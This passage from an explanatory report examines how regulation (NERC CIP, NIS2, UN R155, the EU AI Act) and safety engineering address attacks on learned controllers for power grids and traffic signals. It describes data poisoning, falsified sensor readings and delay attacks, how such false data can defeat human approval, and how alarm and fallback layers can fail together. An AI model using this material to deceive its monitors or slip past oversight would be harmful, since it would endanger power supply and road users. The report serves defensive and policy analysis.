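NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that most of the operational technology that runs generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the rules for medium- and high-impact systems. It also identifies a gap in CIP-012, a standard that protects data in transit between control centres but does not cover readings and automatic generation control signals sent between a power plant and a control centre. These often cross a telecom company's network in protocols with no encryption, integrity checks or protection against replay. An attacker on that network could falsify measurements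 without breaking into the plant or the control centre.

Since 1 July 2026, CIP-012 has also required plans to keep real-time data available and to recover lost links, as Texas RE's *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity* explains. These plans help when an attacker cuts a link, but not when false readings from a plant arrive on time. A study of whether to extend the protection to other links began only in June 2026, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026).

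In one of NERC's hypothetical scenarios, poisoned training data makes an autonomous voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. In the industry survey ranking that Buchanan presented, attacks on AI tools came 18th of 21 risks. The ranking is weak evidence, because the scores were close together and 43 of the 88 responses showed fatigue with the number of risks. None of the roadmap's recommendations deals specifically with AI.

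NERC is also considering a parallel set of standards for cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). These standards would probably cover a vendor that hosted a learned controller outside the utility.

In Europe, the NIS2 directive of 2022 covers many energy companies, as well as road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems. They must manage the risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These duties apply to a learned controller because it is part of those systems. But like the CIP standards, NIS2 sets no test for a policy's decisions.

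UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life before they can get a new model approved. Its list of threats includes one sender posing as many vehicles, as the colluding drivers did in the Monaco simulation. But the regulation does not bind the cities whose traffic signals act on these messages, and the US does not apply it.

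The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the attacks that researchers have studied. It classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. Developers of such systems must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A person must be able to intervene or stop the system, but does not have to approve each action. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

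Companies may still dispute whether a learned controller is a "safety component". The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover many controllers. But its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not needed for it to function. A learned monitor that shuts down an overheating transformer fits that description, but a policy that continuously controls voltage might not. Under the preamble's narrower reading, the Act's duties would not cover the controllers that attackers have most reason to deceive.

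### Why grid operators keep AI advisory

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives staff recommendations. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about trials at another large US operator, cautions that the technology will take time to reach its potential. The British and Dutch operators also leave decisions to staff, while the Swiss operator, Swissgrid, lets a program buy control energy automatically.

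Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use of AI. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

A small learned controller's inputs and choices are easy to record. The simulated traffic signal in Cologne used 16 numbers to make one choice every 10 seconds, so recording both would take about 147,000 numbers a day, well under a megabyte. Recording why the controller made each choice is much harder. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

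Another concern is the burden on staff. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on machine learning in grid operation, partly because operators face too much data. AI might relieve them, but its false alarms could also distract them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is testing control room tools with Amazon, wants to support human oversight without flooding operators with information, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The laboratory also worries that language models produce false information, and is testing systems that combine learning with knowledge of the grid's physics.

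Several of these objections are about language models and forecasting tools, so they do not settle whether a small policy with a narrow task should control a battery or a traffic light. Meanwhile, the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

### Whether a person should approve each action

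Supporters of human approval argue that an operator knows things the controller does not, such as which crew is working on which line, and that making regular decisions keeps staff in practice for an emergency. Opponents argue that approval can be too slow. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) recounts a 2026 NERC warning about large computing loads that dropped off the grid or oscillated within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses". The warning was about data centres, not AI control, but an operator asked to approve a controller's response would have the same few seconds.

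| Task | Typical time between decisions | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control by an inverter | Under a thousandth of a second | Impossible |
| Braking to avoid a crash | Under a second in the worst case | Impossible |
| Automatic generation control | 2 to 6 seconds | Impractical |
| Learned traffic signal | 10 seconds | Impractical across a city |
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | 30 seconds per gantry | Impractical for the whole road |
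| Switching lines in the L2RPN competitions | 5 minutes | Often possible |
| Choosing the next day's grid layout | Hours | Already normal |

The number of decisions, as well as their speed, makes them hard for people to check. The 67 gantries on Interstate 24 together make 134 decisions a minute. If each took a person ten seconds to check, the road would need 23 people on duty at all times. Checking only the changes would reduce the work, but changes come in bursts when traffic is heavy.

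Approval also adds a delay to the feedback loop. An operator who took ten seconds to approve each command could destabilise the grid's frequency, as a delay attack can. Engineers could compensate by making the controller respond less strongly, but it would then correct disturbances more slowly.

Human approval also does little against false data. An operator who relied on the misleading display in the first worked example would have approved every command. A person adds protection only if they have independent information, which is presumably why the joint guidance recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors.

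Conventional automation, such as governors, protective relays and traffic signals, has never needed approval for each action. It follows rules that engineers approved beforehand. A fair objection to treating neural networks the same way is that engineers can read those rules but can't read a network's weights. This objection is weaker for some designs. For example, an engineer could plot the whole of Cui, Jiang and Zhang's frequency policy as a single curve and approve it.

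Human approval and formal proof therefore suit different tasks. Stability proofs work best for fast local controllers, where human approval is impossible. They do not cover policies that choose which power lines to open, but those decisions usually come slowly enough for a person to check. Even under Pan and colleagues' learned attack, the simulated grid run by the Baidu agent took 35 minutes to fail. Traffic signal controllers make too many decisions for people to approve and have no comparable proofs, so they depend more on simple limits such as a maximum wait.

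### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have used them for decades. Neither the joint guidance nor the CIP standards require one for a learned controller. One would still be useful, because each protection relies on an assumption that another protection has to justify.

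Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) once more, and suppose the deviation must not exceed 10. The learned controller uses an accurate sensor on the network. A local backup sensor is accurate only to within 0.5. The argument would go as follows:

- Channel security. The attacker can falsify the networked sensor but cannot reach the backup.
- Detection. An alarm sounds if the two sensors differ by more than 0.5. The backup may itself be wrong by 0.5, so a false reading can be off by at most 1 without setting off the alarm.
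- Physical limits. An error of 1 in the reading becomes 1.1 at the next step, so the safety filter requires 1.1y + u ≤ 8.9.
- Robustness tests. The policy still does its job when readings are wrong by up to 1 and the filter overrules some of its commands.
- Fallback. When the alarm sounds, a simple controller takes over with the backup sensor before anything acts on the false reading. At a deviation of 10 the plant drifts by 1 per step, so the fallback's command must be able to push back by more than that.

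If the attacker can reach the backup sensor, the false reading can be any size, so the filter's margin gives no protection.

Evidence for that first step is often missing. NERC cannot determine how many utilities encrypt the signals they send over telecom networks, and in most robustness studies researchers assume the size of the false data.

Designers also tend to assume the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get through when the failures are independent, but 10% get through when the same false data causes all three to fail. Layers that share a sensor or a computer are likely to fail together, as shutdown logic and alarms did in the US campaign of 2026.

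Tests would have to be much longer than usual. A traffic signal that makes a decision every 10 seconds makes about 3.2 million a year. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one a year is dangerous, a tester would need about 9.5 million independent decisions, or three years of simulated traffic, without a dangerous one. A simulator can generate that many decisions, but successive decisions at one intersection are not independent, and an attacker does not choose situations at random.

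CISA and its partners advise operators to keep updating their models with new data, which is sensible when the plant changes. But test results for one version of a policy do not automatically apply to the next, so the operator would have to repeat at least the robustness tests after every update. The filter and the fallback would need no new evidence as long as their own assumptions still held, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the policy.
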